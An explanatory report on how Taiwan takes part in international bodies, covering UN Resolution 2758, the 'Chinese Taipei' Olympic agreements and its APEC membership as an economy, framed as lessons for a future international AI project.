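# How Taiwan takes part in international bodies, and what an AI project could borrow

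## Why Taiwan takes part under special formulas

Taiwan is a self-governing island democracy of about 23 million people. Its government is still officially called the Republic of China (ROC), though since 1949 it has ruled only Taiwan and some smaller islands. The People's Republic of China (PRC), the government in Beijing, has never controlled Taiwan but claims it as Chinese territory. Taiwan has no seat at the United Nations, and only a dozen countries had diplomatic relations with it in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan and the International Community* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress.

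Taiwan nevertheless belongs to dozens of intergovernmental bodies. The Taiwanese government's *Foreign Affairs* page, whose latest entries date from 2023, reports full membership in 45 intergovernmental organisations and their subsidiary bodies, and observer or other status in 28. *Taiwan and International Organizations*, edited by Börjesson and Chen (2024), gives 40 full memberships. The gap may come from older data or a different definition of a subsidiary body.

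Taiwan takes part in the best-known of these bodies under other names, and often not as a state. It is "Taipei, China" at the Asian Development Bank, an "economy" in Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) and a "separate customs territory" in the World Trade Organization (WTO). Each of these arrangements is a participation formula, which combines a name, a legal category, a set of rights and a procedure by which others consent.

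### Two governments and one seat

When revolutionaries founded the ROC on the Chinese mainland in 1912, Taiwan was not part of it. The Qing Empire had ceded the island to Japan in 1895, and Japan held it until the end of the Second World War. In the Cairo Declaration of 1943, the leaders of the United States, Britain and the ROC stated that Taiwan should go to the ROC, and in October 1945 ROC forces accepted the Japanese surrender on Taiwan and took control. The Communist Party then won the civil war on the mainland and established the PRC in 1949, and the defeated ROC government under Chiang Kai-shek retreated to Taiwan. The United States recognised that government as China's for another 29 years (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. "One-China" Policy and Taiwan*, 2025).

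Japan gave up sovereignty over Taiwan in the San Francisco treaty, but the treaty left unclear who received it. *Taiwan*, a 2011 essay from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, includes this ambiguity in a long list of contested events. People who call Taiwan's status undetermined usually start from it. Beijing answers that the Allied victory of 1945 had already returned the island to China.

At the UN, the ROC kept China's seat, including its permanent place on the Security Council. By 1971 support for seating Beijing was too broad to resist, and the dispute was over what would happen to Taipei. The UN's Repertory of Practice lists the rival drafts. Twenty-three states proposed giving the PRC all of China's rights and expelling Chiang's representatives. Another group of 22 wanted the Assembly to treat expulsion as an "important question", which would have required a two-thirds majority.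 A further draft, which Washington also backed, proposed "dual representation", under which the PRC would join and the ROC would stay.

On 25 October 1971 the Assembly rejected the two-thirds requirement and then adopted the first draft as Resolution 2758. The vote was 76 to 35 with 17 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 26 October 1971 from the Secretary-General* (1971). The dual-representation draft never came to a vote. The resolution received 68 per cent of the 111 votes for and against, which is more than two-thirds, though some delegations might have voted differently if the requirement had applied.

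### What Resolution 2758 settled

In the one-sentence operative paragraph, the Assembly restores the PRC's rights, recognises its delegates as "the only legitimate representatives of China to the United Nations", and decides to "expel forthwith the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek" from the UN and "all the organizations related to it". The names "Taiwan" and "Republic of China" do not appear. The American Institute in Taiwan, the unofficial US mission in Taipei, keeps a copy of the text online.

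Beijing holds that this settled Taiwan's status throughout the UN system. In *China's Position Paper on the United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argues that a new government replaced an old one within the same country in 1949, so China's territory, including Taiwan, did not change. The ministry says that the UN accepts representatives only from sovereign states, and that Taiwan has no right to send any because it is part of China and not a state. In its view, the PRC already represents the whole country. The ministry also says that the resolution could not properly have called Taipei's delegates representatives of the Republic of China, because by 1971 the government there had no authority to act for China. It notes that UN documents have since used the label "Taiwan, Province of China", and that the Secretariat's lawyers have advised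 that the UN considers Taiwan "a province of China with no separate status".

Taipei, Washington and several parliaments read the resolution more narrowly, as a decision only about who represents China. Lambert, an American diplomat, argued that it has no bearing on any country's own choices about relations with Taiwan and is not a UN institutional position on Taiwan's ultimate political status (Taipei Times, 2024). In March 2025 the State Department added that the resolution does not rule out Taiwan's "meaningful participation" in the UN system. According to the Congressional Research Service, since 2024 the European Parliament and parliaments in Australia, Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom have passed motions challenging Beijing's reading.

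The central question is where the premise that Taiwan belongs to China comes from. The ministry itself calls the one-China principle the "premise and foundation" of Resolution 2758. Anyone who already accepts that premise can derive Taiwan's exclusion from the UN without the resolution, whose operative sentence contains nothing to persuade those who doubt it. One reason the resolution does not address Taiwan's status is that neither Beijing nor the ROC was asking for a separate Taiwanese seat. The Foreign Policy Research Institute essay explains that in Chiang's day the ROC agreed that there was one China and that Taiwan was in it, and disputed only which government was the proper one. Beijing replies that many delegations said in the 1971 debate that Taiwan was part of China. That may well be so, but the Assembly did not write it into the text it adopted.

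So the narrower reading fits the wording better. In practice, though, the Secretariat follows something close to Beijing's view, which is an obstacle for any UN agency that wants Taiwan to take part. Even the resolution's phrase about related organisations doesn't cover bodies outside the UN system. Yet the Congressional Research Service notes that Beijing has persuaded governments to cite the resolution when expelling Taiwan from some of those bodies too.

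Governments have made more public statements about the dispute lately, but their positions have changed little. In September 2025 the American Institute in Taiwan stated that wartime documents such as the Cairo Declaration did not determine Taiwan's political status, and the State Department confirmed that this was the US position (Taipei Times, 2025). Beijing published its position paper later that month. A year later, Taipei opened its annual campaign for a place in the UN system and planned to have its remaining diplomatic partners write jointly to the Secretary-General, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan launches annual campaign for U.N. inclusion* (2026). Its foreign ministry also claimed new support from the European Union. According to 張 (2026), in *2758號決議隻字未提台灣! 外交部籲聯合國勿配合中國消滅中華民國*, the EU had recently pointed out that Resolution 2758 transferred China's representation from one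 set of delegates to another and does not contain the word Taiwan.

Beijing rejects the charge of misreading. On 30 September 2026 a spokesperson for its Taiwan Affairs Office called it a distortion of facts, in Xinhua's *Firm opposition to "Taiwan independence" serves common interests of China, U.S* (2026). People's Daily's *联大第2758号决议权威不容撼动* (2026), a commentary for the 55th anniversary, went further and invoked estoppel, the legal rule that a party may not go back on a position it has long held and others have relied on. It argued that states that have practised the one-China principle for decades have fixed their own legal position and can no longer deny it. This argument works only against states that have accepted the principle.

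### One principle, many policies

The one-China principle is Beijing's position that there is one China, that Taiwan is an inalienable part of it, and that the PRC is its sole legal government. A one-China policy is what another government has agreed to say and do about that claim, and these policies differ by country.

In the communiqué of December 1978 that set up diplomatic relations, the United States "recognizes" the PRC as the sole legal government of China but only "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. In 1982 President Reagan assured Taipei that Washington had not agreed to take any position on sovereignty over the island. Beijing says that 183 countries have established relations with it on the basis of the one-China principle. That figure is accurate as a count of diplomatic relations, but it overstates how many governments accept the claim to Taiwan,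 because it includes the United States, which does not accept it.

The distinction leaves room for Taiwan in international bodies. Since 1994 American policy has been to support Taiwan's membership in bodies that don't require statehood and its "meaningful participation" in those that do. In February 2025 the State Department loosened the wording on its website to membership "where applicable", Nukta reported. In the same update it dropped the sentence saying that the United States does not support Taiwan independence. Brookings (2026) treats that omission as one reason to doubt the administration's commitment to every element of the policy. Beijing has pressed Washington to oppose independence outright. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House in September 2026, the top US envoy to Beijing said that US policy on Taiwan had not changed (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged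 after Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). Taiwan's deputy foreign minister said the same two days later (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi summit*, 2026).

When Washington ended diplomatic relations with Taipei in 1979, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which assigns unofficial dealings with the island to a nonprofit corporation, the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT). *The U.S. Policy Toward Taiwan Beyond Donald Trump* (Chu and Julienne, 2026) describes AIT as the primary diplomatic and security liaison, so it does most of what an embassy would do. Its counterpart in Washington is the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO). AIT and TECRO sign any written agreements between the two sides, so neither government has to sign alongside the other. Taiwan has unofficial offices in 58 UN member states.

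### Why Taipei refused to share, and why it stopped refusing

Beijing insists on one Chinese delegation per organisation, and Taipei once did too. For Chiang, accepting a seat next to the PRC would have meant admitting that a second legitimate Chinese government existed. The page *UN General Assembly Resolution 2758* on Taiwan Handbook, a small reference site, records that he refused dual representation even though Washington would have supported it. The encyclopedia article *Taiwan and the United Nations* recounts that Beijing likewise at first boycotted or left bodies where Taipei had a seat.

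The rule of one China per body favoured Taipei while most governments recognised it. After 1971, Taipei lost one seat after another under the same rule, and in 1979 it lost its American embassy too. By then, it had to leave a body if it refused to share membership with Beijing.

Democratisation then changed the aims of the government in Taipei. Political reform began in the mid-1980s, and in 1996 voters in Taiwan chose their president directly for the first time. A government elected only by the people of Taiwan has little reason to claim to represent the mainland, and the Heritage Foundation (2024) dates the change in Taipei's aims at the UN to the 1990s. In 1999 President Lee Teng-hui described relations across the strait as close to state-to-state. His successor, Chen Shui-bian, tried and failed to join the UN under the name Taiwan. The foreign ministry now says that the ROC and the PRC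 are not subordinate to each other and that only Taiwan's elected government can represent its people.

Isolation seems to explain why Taiwan first accepted special formulas, since Taipei agreed to the name "Chinese Taipei" for the Olympics in 1981, before the political reforms had started. Democracy better explains why it never went back to the old claim, and why it now asks to take part alongside Beijing in bodies it would once have left.

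### What taking part can mean

The terms member, observer, guest and signatory are easy to confuse. A member shares in an organisation's decisions, usually by voting, and accepts its rules and dues. An observer may attend and usually speak but cannot vote, which was Taiwan's position at the World Health Assembly from 2009 to 2016. A guest attends a particular meeting at the invitation of someone with the power to invite. A signatory is a party whose representative has signed a text. Signing a treaty does not always bind the signer, since many treaties also require ratification, and some declarations bind nobody. Taiwan has both attended without signing and taken on duties without joining.

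A label such as "observer" therefore gives away rather little about how good a seat is. Four questions do better, and the drafters of any new body, an international AI project included, would have to answer all of them:

1. Under what name does Taiwan take part?
2. As what kind of entity?
3. With what rights?
4. By whose continuing consent?

Governments often fight over names, even outside international organisations. In 2025 South Africa unilaterally renamed Taiwan's "Taipei Liaison Offices" as "Taipei Commercial Offices", after pressure from Beijing over the office in Pretoria.

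Taiwan has done well in bodies that admit participants other than states and badly in those that are, or claim to be, for states only. The International Monetary Fund limits membership to "countries", which is awkward even for Taiwan's friends. A bill that passed the US House of Representatives would require the American governor at the Fund to support Taiwan's admission, but the State Department does not recognise Taiwan as a sovereign state. States-only rules have been applied loosely before. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute essay, the Belorussian and Ukrainian Soviet republics were UN members although hardly anyone thought them separate states. But they had the Soviet Union's support, whereas Beijing opposes Taiwan's membership.

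Participants' rights vary more than their titles. Two participants at the same meeting may have different rights to vote, propose a text, see the working papers or speak before a decision is made.

The need for consent is the easiest to overlook, because a formula can seem settled for years while others still have the power to end it. Taiwan became a permanent observer at the six-country Central American Parliament in 1999. In 2023 the parliament voted to expel Taiwan and invited the PRC to take its place.

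## The name "Chinese Taipei" and the Olympic agreement

Taiwan's athletes have competed as "Chinese Taipei" at every Olympics since 1984. Taipei is the island's capital, but people in Taiwan don't generally call their country Chinese Taipei. The name came out of a long dispute in the International Olympic Committee (IOC), the association in Switzerland that runs the Games. The IOC passed a resolution on the name in 1979 and signed an agreement with Taiwan's Olympic committee in 1981.

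The name works because "Chinese" is ambiguous in English. Beijing takes it to mean that the place belongs to the Chinese state, while Taipei takes it to mean that the people are Chinese in language and culture. Similar place names don't show which reading is correct, since French Guiana is part of France but British Columbia is not part of Britain. "Taipei" helped too, because it is the name of a city and leaves open how much territory goes with it. Beijing would not accept "Taiwan" alone because it treats that name as a claim to independence. The government in Taipei didn't want it either, because in the 1970s it still claimed the rest of China.

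### What Taipei turned down in Montreal

Canada had recognised Beijing and refused to admit a team called the Republic of China to the Montreal Games of 1976. *Side-Swiped* (Pound, 2015) recounts that the IOC offered to let Taipei's team take part by marching behind the Olympic flag, with a placard showing the Olympic rings, a blank placard or no placard. The team refused. At the last moment Canada agreed to allow the team's flag and anthem, but the team still withdrew.

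Huang (2012), in *Die Republik China in der Olympischen Bewegung*, a dissertation based largely on the IOC's archives, calls the withdrawal a mistake made on incomplete information. Taiwan's premier knew that the Americans had suggested competing as "Chinese Taipei" with the national flag and anthem, but his Olympic committee had not told him that the United States would boycott the Games if the IOC rejected those terms. If that account is right, Taipei passed up a better version of the formula than the one it accepted five years later.

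### The Nagoya resolution of 1979

Beijing had left the IOC in 1958 because Taipei was a member. In 1977 it told the IOC's president, Lord Killanin, that it alone represented China and that Taiwanese athletes should have to qualify on the mainland. Beijing softened its terms in 1979, after the United States switched recognition from Taipei to Beijing and Beijing began to appeal to Taiwan for peaceful reunification. According to Taiwan Insight's *Taiwan in the Olympics* (2024), Beijing's sports federation then proposed that Taipei's committee could stay as a local entity, without the ROC's name, flag or anthem. Taipei's committee answered that it could change its name if it kept the same status and rights as every other committee.

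From then on the two sides argued mostly about rank, sometimes over a few words. At an IOC session in Montevideo in April 1979, the draft resolution would have recognised "the Chinese Olympic Committee" and maintained recognition of "the committee located in Taipei". Lance Cross, a member from New Zealand, insisted on equal status. *N.Z. blocks China*, a press report kept by the National Library of New Zealand, describes how the text was changed so that Beijing's committee was also "located in" a city. The members voted 36 to 30 to recognise both committees and left the names, flags and anthems to the executive board.

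In Nagoya that October, the board replaced Cross's symmetrical terms with unequal ones. It proposed that Beijing's body be called the Chinese Olympic Committee, with no city in its name, and use the PRC's flag and anthem. Taipei's would be called the Chinese Taipei Olympic Committee and use a flag, anthem and emblem "other than those used at present", which the board would have to approve. Taipei's committee would also have to amend its constitution by 1 January 1980. The members voted by post and passed the resolution by 62 to 17, with two abstentions.

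Before the ballots were in, Song Zhong, the secretary-general of Beijing's Olympic committee, declared that Taipei's committee "is recognized as a local body of China". The resolution contains no such phrase. In January 1980 he told the IOC that Taipei's placard at the Lake Placid Winter Games had to read "Taipei, China" or "Taiwan, China". The IOC's director instead instructed the organisers to announce the team only as "Chinese Taipei". The IOC never adopted Beijing's interpretation, but it did not publicly contradict it either.

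### The Lausanne agreement of 1981

Henry Hsu, the IOC member from Taiwan, had already sued the IOC in Lausanne together with Taipei's committee. They argued that the Montevideo decision had made the two committees equal, yet only Taipei's now had to change its symbols. In January 1980 the judge held that the committee could not sue, and that Hsu could but had suffered no personal harm, and Hsu appealed.

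The lawsuit was not strong, but the IOC plainly wanted to be rid of it. Taipei was in a worse position, because the organisers of the Moscow Games did not invite its team and its sports associations had to change their names or lose their places in the international federations. João Havelange, the president of world football's governing body, negotiated with Hsu on behalf of the IOC's new president, Juan Antonio Samaranch. Hsu offered to drop the suit and bring about the change of name in return for a guarantee of equality. The IOC's board decided that all members would have to sign a declaration binding them to its rules and resolutions, to prevent another such lawsuit.

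Samaranch and Shen Chia-ming, the president of Taipei's committee, signed the agreement on 23 March 1981. Together with the decisions that carried it out, it set these terms:

- **Name:** Chinese Taipei Olympic Committee, in English only. The French text of the Nagoya resolution had used "Taipei de Chine", which is much closer to "Taipei of China".
- **Flag and emblem:** a new design, approved by the IOC. It shows a five-petalled plum blossom, the ROC's national flower, on a white ground, with the white sun of the ROC's national emblem inside it and the Olympic rings below.
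- **Anthem:** not the ROC's national anthem. In 1983 the delegation adopted the song that the ROC plays when it raises its flag.
- **Place in the order:** the code TPE and a position under T, away from China's CHN.
- **Equal treatment:** the right to take part "with the same status and the same rights" as every other national committee, in the words quoted by Canadian Sport History's *Taiwan back in Olympics*.
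- **Sports federations:** the IOC's help in keeping or regaining Taiwan's memberships.

Taipei gave up the ROC's name and its official flag and anthem, though it managed to bring back a fair amount of national symbolism. Beijing gave up its demand to be the only Chinese committee, which had kept it out for two decades. Taiwan's equality with other teams was partly formal. In 1980 the IOC had changed its rules so that all teams could use the flags and anthems of their delegations instead of those of their states. Hsu wanted every team to do so, but nearly all kept using their national ones, while Taiwan had to use its delegation's.

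The 1981 Lausanne agreement is between the IOC and Taipei's Olympic committee. The IOC had needed Beijing's acceptance in 1979 to bring China back into the Olympics, but Beijing did not sign the 1981 agreement, so it cannot end the arrangement by withdrawing consent. It would have to persuade the IOC to break a written promise. Taipei also cannot get a better name unless the IOC agrees.

### A committee, not a government

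The IOC recognises national Olympic committees, not states. The Olympic Charter of the time defined a "country" as any country, state or territory that the IOC accepted as a committee's area of jurisdiction, so a committee could be a full member without anyone deciding whether its territory was a state. When sports federations discussed Taiwan's membership in 1977, an official from world football pointed out that Switzerland wasn't in the UN either. In 1978 a UN legal official advised Killanin that under Resolution 2758 Taiwan was part of the PRC, but the IOC kept Taipei's committee.

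The distinction also made it easier for Taipei to compromise. Since 1960 its committee had repeatedly told the IOC that it ran sport only on Taiwan and the nearby islands, while its government still meant to retake the mainland. Pound records that Killanin drew attention to this difference in Montreal. The committee could therefore take a name that matched what it did without the government having to renounce anything.

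The two have not always agreed since. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the organisers planned to carry the torch from Vietnam to Taipei and then to Hong Kong and Macau, and called Taipei the first stop on the domestic leg. Huang reports that Taipei's committee found a handover between two recognised Olympic committees acceptable, and its president had signed minutes agreeing to the route. The government objected to Taipei being grouped with two Chinese territories, and the committee had to refuse the torch.

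The formula defines a place for Taiwan's Olympic committee but not for its ministers. At the Asian Games in Nagoya in September 2026, Taiwan's sports minister, Lee Yang, could not at first join his team's welcome and flag-raising. The Olympic Council of Asia attributed this to a misunderstanding, according to ABC News' *Olympic Council of Asia president says politics have already entered* (2026). But in ETTV America's *亞運／李洋率隊出席升旗典禮遭打壓？* (2026), Taipei's committee said that the organisers had made last-minute requests, some of which conflicted with its long-standing principles, and that the ceremony began about an hour and a half late. The committee's flag was still raised. A month later, Lee stayed away from the opening of the Asian Para Games in the same city in protest at a sudden change to his accreditation, which had described him as "Sports Minister", according to Focus Taiwan's *李スポーツ相、アジアパラ開会式をボイコット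 参加証「大臣」区分が突如変更／台湾* (2026).

### Zhonghua, Zhongguo and a comma

The Chinese language has no single word as vague as the English word "Chinese", so a translator has to choose between *Zhonghua*, which describes Chinese culture, language and people, and *Zhongguo*, the ordinary name for the country. Taipei uses *Zhonghua Taibei*. Beijing preferred *Zhongguo Taibei*, or "China Taipei", which follows the pattern of its name for Hong Kong's team.

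For eight years each side used its own Chinese translation of the name at home, and the English-only rule meant the IOC did not have to choose between them. The choice became urgent when Taiwan wanted to send teams to the mainland, especially to the 1990 Asian Games in Beijing. On 6 April 1989 the two Olympic committees signed an agreement in Hong Kong. Under it, organisers of events on the mainland would use *Zhonghua Taibei* in documents, correspondence, name boards and broadcasts. This was the translation Taipei wanted, although the agreement twice calls Taiwan the "Taiwan region". Taiwanese gymnasts competed on the mainland eleven days after the signing.

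The agreement does not govern every use of the name. Before the 2008 Games, Chinese officials and the state news agency used *Zhongguo Taibei*. When Taipei's committee protested, a spokesman for Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office replied that the agreement bound only the Chinese Olympic Committee, not the press. The press switched to the agreed *Zhonghua Taibei* once Taiwan had elected a president whom Beijing liked better. At the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing, the stadium announcer introduced the team as *Zhonghua Taibei*, while the commentator on state television called it *Zhongguo Taibei*. Even the agreed translation caused trouble in 2008, when the hosts ordered the opening parade by the number of strokes in each team's Chinese name. Because *Zhonghua* and *Zhongguo* begin with the same character, Taiwan would have marched next to Hong Kong. Taipei's committee objected, and the Central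 African Republic walked between them.

In English, "Taipei, China" and "Chinese Taipei" differ in meaning mainly because of the comma. An address puts the smaller place before the comma and the larger one after it, as in "Osaka, Japan", so "Taipei, China" locates the city in China. "Chinese Taipei" uses an adjective instead, which allows that reading but doesn't require it.

Taiwan helped found the Asian Development Bank in 1966 as the Republic of China (ROC). When Beijing joined in 1986, the bank renamed Taiwan "Taipei,China", with a comma and no space. Taipei kept its membership but boycotted the next two annual meetings, returning under protest in 1988. It could in principle still have said that the "China" after the comma meant the ROC, but few people would have read it that way when Beijing's delegates were attending as the People's Republic of China.

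Song Zhong's other suggestion in 1980, "Taiwan, China", is even less ambiguous. It names the whole island in the same form as "Hong Kong, China", and Taipei rejects it because it presents Taiwan as a region under the PRC.

### The vote to compete as "Taiwan"

By 2018 many people in Taiwan wanted their teams to compete as "Taiwan", a name their government had once refused. Wang (2021) notes the irony and attributes the change to democracy and a distinct Taiwanese identity, which is strongest among the young. Chi Cheng, who won an Olympic bronze medal in 1968, led a campaign for a referendum on the name. According to the Taipei Times, the question on the ballot was whether Taiwan's teams should apply to enter every international sporting event as "Taiwan", including the 2020 Tokyo Games.

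The IOC wrote to Taipei in May, October and November of that year that it would not approve a change. In the third letter, it based its refusal on the 1981 agreement, according to the Taipei Times (2018). The IOC also cited a Charter rule, quoted by Asia Times, that lets it suspend or withdraw recognition from a national committee if a law or government act hampers the committee's work or the expression of its will.

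Yang Chung-ho, a former head of Taiwan's sports administration who supported the campaign, told the Taipei Times that he had read the whole Charter and found no rule against changing a name. Another supporter pointed out that when the IOC suspended Brazil's committee over corruption charges against its former president, Brazilian athletes could still compete. The campaigners were probably right that an application alone need not have kept any athlete out of the Tokyo Games. But the IOC has to approve a committee's name, and it had already refused three times. A Yes vote would most likely have led to a rejected application, with some chance of suspension as well.

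Athletes took much the same view, and more than 50 of them urged a No vote at a news conference organised by Taipei's committee (Daily Sabah, 2018). The government did not back the change. On 24 November about 5.77 million people, or 55 per cent, voted against the change and 4.76 million voted for it. Hioe (2018) attributes the defeat mainly to fear that China would press the IOC to shut Taiwan out of the Tokyo Olympics. The result is therefore poor evidence that voters liked the name "Chinese Taipei".

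By then, Taiwan had already lost an event over the debate. In July 2018, the East Asian Olympic Committee voted to take the 2019 East Asian Youth Games away from Taichung, a city in central Taiwan. According to Global Voices, a spokesperson for Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office said this was a response to the referendum. Taiwan had not yet voted on changing its name. The IOC's promise of equal treatment did not stop a regional body from withdrawing the event.

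### What the name buys and what it costs

The rules still applied at the 2026 Asian Games in Nagoya, where Taiwan competed as Chinese Taipei and without its national flag. It sent 482 athletes in 38 sports, and by 1 October they had won 42 medals, three of them gold, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's medal standing at 2026 Aichi-Nagoya Asian Games* (2026).

The case for keeping the name is that few of Taiwan's places in international bodies have lasted as long on such good terms, and its Olympic place has survived bad relations with Beijing. Taiwan won its first two Olympic gold medals in 2004, under a president whom Beijing denounced as a separatist. Athletes also have short careers, so a later government could not make up for an Olympics they missed.

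The case against the name is that it misinforms people. Chi Cheng complained that Taiwan was "the sole IOC member banned from using our own country's name", as ABC Australia reported. Inquirer Sports' *Olympic referendum* (2018) described Chinese Taipei as a make-believe country. Someone who doesn't know about the 1981 agreement may well conclude that the team comes from a part of China. It is hard to know how many viewers do, and at the stadium they also see a separate team with its own flag and its own place under T.

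The objection gets stronger as the name moves away from sport. Huang describes how the name spread after 1981 because governments that did not want to offend Beijing asked Taiwan to use it in other organisations too. SETN's *亞運／又矮化台灣？* (2026) reported that in September 2026 people registering on the Asian Games ticket site found "Chinese Taipei" but not "Taiwan" in the list of nationalities. Those spectators were not members of any Olympic committee. Taipei accepted the name in Lausanne in exchange for equal status, which an organisation does not provide if it copies only the name.

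## Membership as an economy in APEC

APEC is a forum where 21 members around the Pacific discuss trade, investment and related policy. Ministers founded it in Canberra in 1989, and the members' leaders have met once a year since 1993. Taiwan joined in 1991 as "Chinese Taipei", the name it had accepted for the Olympics a decade earlier. *No Need to Beg China?* (2016), a history of the accession, describes APEC as the first intergovernmental organisation Taiwan had joined since 1971.

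Taiwan's membership has no expiry date, but a different member hosts the meetings each year. In 2026 the host was China.

### What a member economy is

APEC calls its participants "member economies", and an economy can be a state, a colony or a place whose status is in dispute. In a statement on membership, APEC ministers asked that applicants do a relatively high share of their trade with existing members, pursue market-driven policies and accept the forum's aims.

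The term "economy" comes with rules for how meetings are run. The APEC Secretariat's *Guidelines for Hosting APEC Meetings* (2014), a draft sent to members' senior officials for approval, advises against using flags, emblems or anthems because these may imply a member's "political status". Speakers and documents should refer to "members" or "economies". The rules apply to every member, so Taiwan's delegation does not stand out for lacking a national flag the way its Olympic team does.

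Beijing and Taipei still disagree about what the term "economy" means for Taiwan, but they don't have to settle this before a meeting can start. EyeShenzhen, an information site in the host city, carries a bilingual handbook for the 2026 meetings. The handbook says China joined "as a sovereign state" while Hong Kong and Chinese Taipei joined as "regional economies". Its Chinese text uses *Zhongguo Taibei*, the translation that Taipei rejected in its Olympic dispute. Taipei considers itself the equal of every other member.

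### Three admissions at once

Britain still governed Hong Kong in 1991, so its Foreign and Commonwealth Office followed the membership talks closely. According to *Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC)* (1991), a file from the office's Hong Kong department, Beijing suggested that China join as a member and Hong Kong and Taiwan as observers. Observers may now attend APEC's ministerial meetings, but decisions need only the members' agreement, so Taiwan would have had no veto. The existing members opposed the idea and wanted a formula that would let Hong Kong and Taiwan take part fully "without prejudice to China's views on sovereignty". South Korea, as host of the next ministers' meeting, had the job of finding one.

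Hong Kong's application probably helped Taiwan's. Hong Kong was a British colony and clearly not a state, so APEC needed a category for non-states whatever it decided about Taiwan. Hong Kong became "Hong Kong, China" when Beijing took it over in 1997, while Taiwan has kept the name "Chinese Taipei".

In late August, Lee See-young, an assistant minister at South Korea's foreign ministry, told a British official that the members had agreed to admit all three, as the FCO file records. The admissions became formal at the ministers' meeting in Seoul that November. The declaration the ministers adopted there (APEC, 1991) names "the People's Republic of China" in full and lists "Chinese Taipei" between Singapore and Thailand, where it would fall alphabetically under T, for Taipei.

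*No Need to Beg China?* attributes Taipei's admission to changes in Taiwan, in its surroundings and in the negotiations, not only to Beijing's attitude. One advantage for Taipei was that Beijing was also still an applicant. Admission requires the consensus of existing members, so China could refuse to join on the terms offered, but it could not veto Taiwan's entry the way it can in bodies where it is already a member.

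Taipei and Beijing signed separate memoranda of understanding with APEC. Taiwan's foreign ministry described both in May 2026, Taiwan News reported. The ministry said Taiwan's memorandum does not mention the one-China principle and stipulates that Taiwan takes part on an equal basis with other members. It said that in China's memorandum, APEC was "taking note of" the principle, not agreeing to it. The distinction is fair, and resembles Washington's practice of only "acknowledging" Beijing's position on Taiwan. But this is Taipei's account of the wording, and Beijing also cites the memoranda in support of its position, usually without quoting them.

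Using two documents let each government sign a text it could accept, but it also let each later accuse the other of breaking the terms.

### Why Taiwan's president sends an envoy

Commentators generally read the 1991 memorandum as barring Taiwan's foreign minister and deputy foreign ministers from APEC meetings, while allowing more junior officials from their ministry. Jonathan Sun, who heads one of the ministry's departments, travelled to Shenzhen with a group from the ministry in December 2025.

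The basis for keeping the president away is less clear. Taiwan's Presidential Office says that the president's envoy attends under the 1991 memorandum, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Keeps APEC Seat as Scholars Warn of Great-Power Exclusion* (2026). The Diplomat's *Taiwan Is Attending the APEC Summit, Too* (2023) describes an "unwritten rule" that the chief delegate should be a civilian and not a head of state or a government figure. The unwritten rule seems the more likely basis, because APEC's leaders first met in Seattle in November 1993, two years after Taiwan joined, so the negotiators in 1991 had no leaders' meetings to write rules for. Most likely, governments extended a restriction on ministers to the leaders' meetings, and it became custom as Taiwan kept sending envoys.

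The envoys are normally former officials or business executives. President Tsai Ing-wen sent the politician James Soong and Morris Chang, the founder of the chipmaker TSMC, who went for the seventh time in 2023. President Lai Ching-te, who took office in 2024, chose Lin Hsin-i, one of his advisers, as his first envoy. Envoys use the meetings to talk to senior members of friendly delegations, such as the American and Japanese, but have less contact with the Chinese. Lin told the Taipei Times and other media that he waved to Xi Jinping at the 2024 summit in Peru, but that they did not shake hands or speak.

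Under the hosting guidelines, each member chooses its own delegation, but in practice Taipei has had to choose someone the host will let in.

### Shanghai in 2001 and Beijing in 2014

China first hosted the APEC leaders' meeting in 2001, in Shanghai, and notified Taipei by fax. President Chen Shui-bian, whose party rejected Beijing's claim to the island, chose Li Yuan-tsu, a former vice-president, as his envoy. Beijing refused him and insisted that Taiwan could send only an official responsible for economic affairs, according to 林 (2026), in *中國只發email邀請 卓榮泰：不輕言放棄出席APEC*. Taipei stayed away from the leaders' meeting rather than replace him.

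The other leaders met without Taiwan and issued a joint declaration. APEC makes decisions by consensus, but that protects only the members who attend. Taiwan kept its membership and took part in later summits as before.

When the leaders next met in China, in Beijing in 2014, relations were much better. President Ma Ying-jeou asked to attend in person and offered to meet Xi there. Beijing replied that APEC was not a suitable occasion for leaders from the two sides to meet. Ma sent Vincent Siew instead, and Siew met Xi. Like Li, Siew was a former vice-president, so rank cannot explain why Beijing accepted one and refused the other. Siew's experience as economics minister may have helped, but Beijing's view of the government that sent him probably mattered more.

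The invitation was also delivered differently. Taipei had asked for a Chinese official of at least deputy-minister rank to bring it, and after negotiations Beijing sent the deputy head of its Taiwan Affairs Office. In the commentary *【觀點】一封電郵寄達的APEC邀請函*, policy researcher 魯 (2026) points out that the two governments had regular official contacts at the time. In his view, the delivery resulted from those contacts and did not oblige Beijing to do the same in future.

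### Promises before Shenzhen

A prospective host needs every member's endorsement, including Taiwan's, so China's wish to host in 2026 gave Taipei a chance to bargain. Taipei wanted equal treatment, respect for APEC's rules and protection for its delegates. Hsu Szu-chien, deputy secretary-general of Taiwan's National Security Council, said in November 2024 that other members also had concerns, and that their consensus meant Beijing had made promises to address them. A year later, Taiwan's foreign ministry announced that China had given written assurances on equal treatment and personal safety (TVBS News, 2025).

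The assurances soon proved less firm than they had sounded. China's foreign ministry said it would fulfil its obligations as host (Free Malaysia Today, *China dismisses Taiwan safety concerns about hosting Apec next year*, 2025), but it also wanted Taiwan's participation to comply with the one-China principle. Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, called this an extra condition and promised countermeasures (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan to counter China's 'extra condition' to its APEC participation*, 2025). He also accused Beijing of going back on a commitment to "equal" participation (The Annapurna Express, *Taiwan says China has added conditions to its attendance at Apec summit*).

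Many of the meetings still went well. Sun told the Taipei Times that the officials' meeting in Shenzhen in December 2025 had gone "smoothly and safely", without political suppression. In May 2026 Taipei named Yang Jen-ni, a minister without portfolio, to lead its delegation to the trade ministers' meeting in Suzhou. Analysts quoted in the South China Morning Post's *How Taiwan's Apec attendance could test Beijing's cross-strait pragmatism* thought both sides were trying to preserve a workable status quo.

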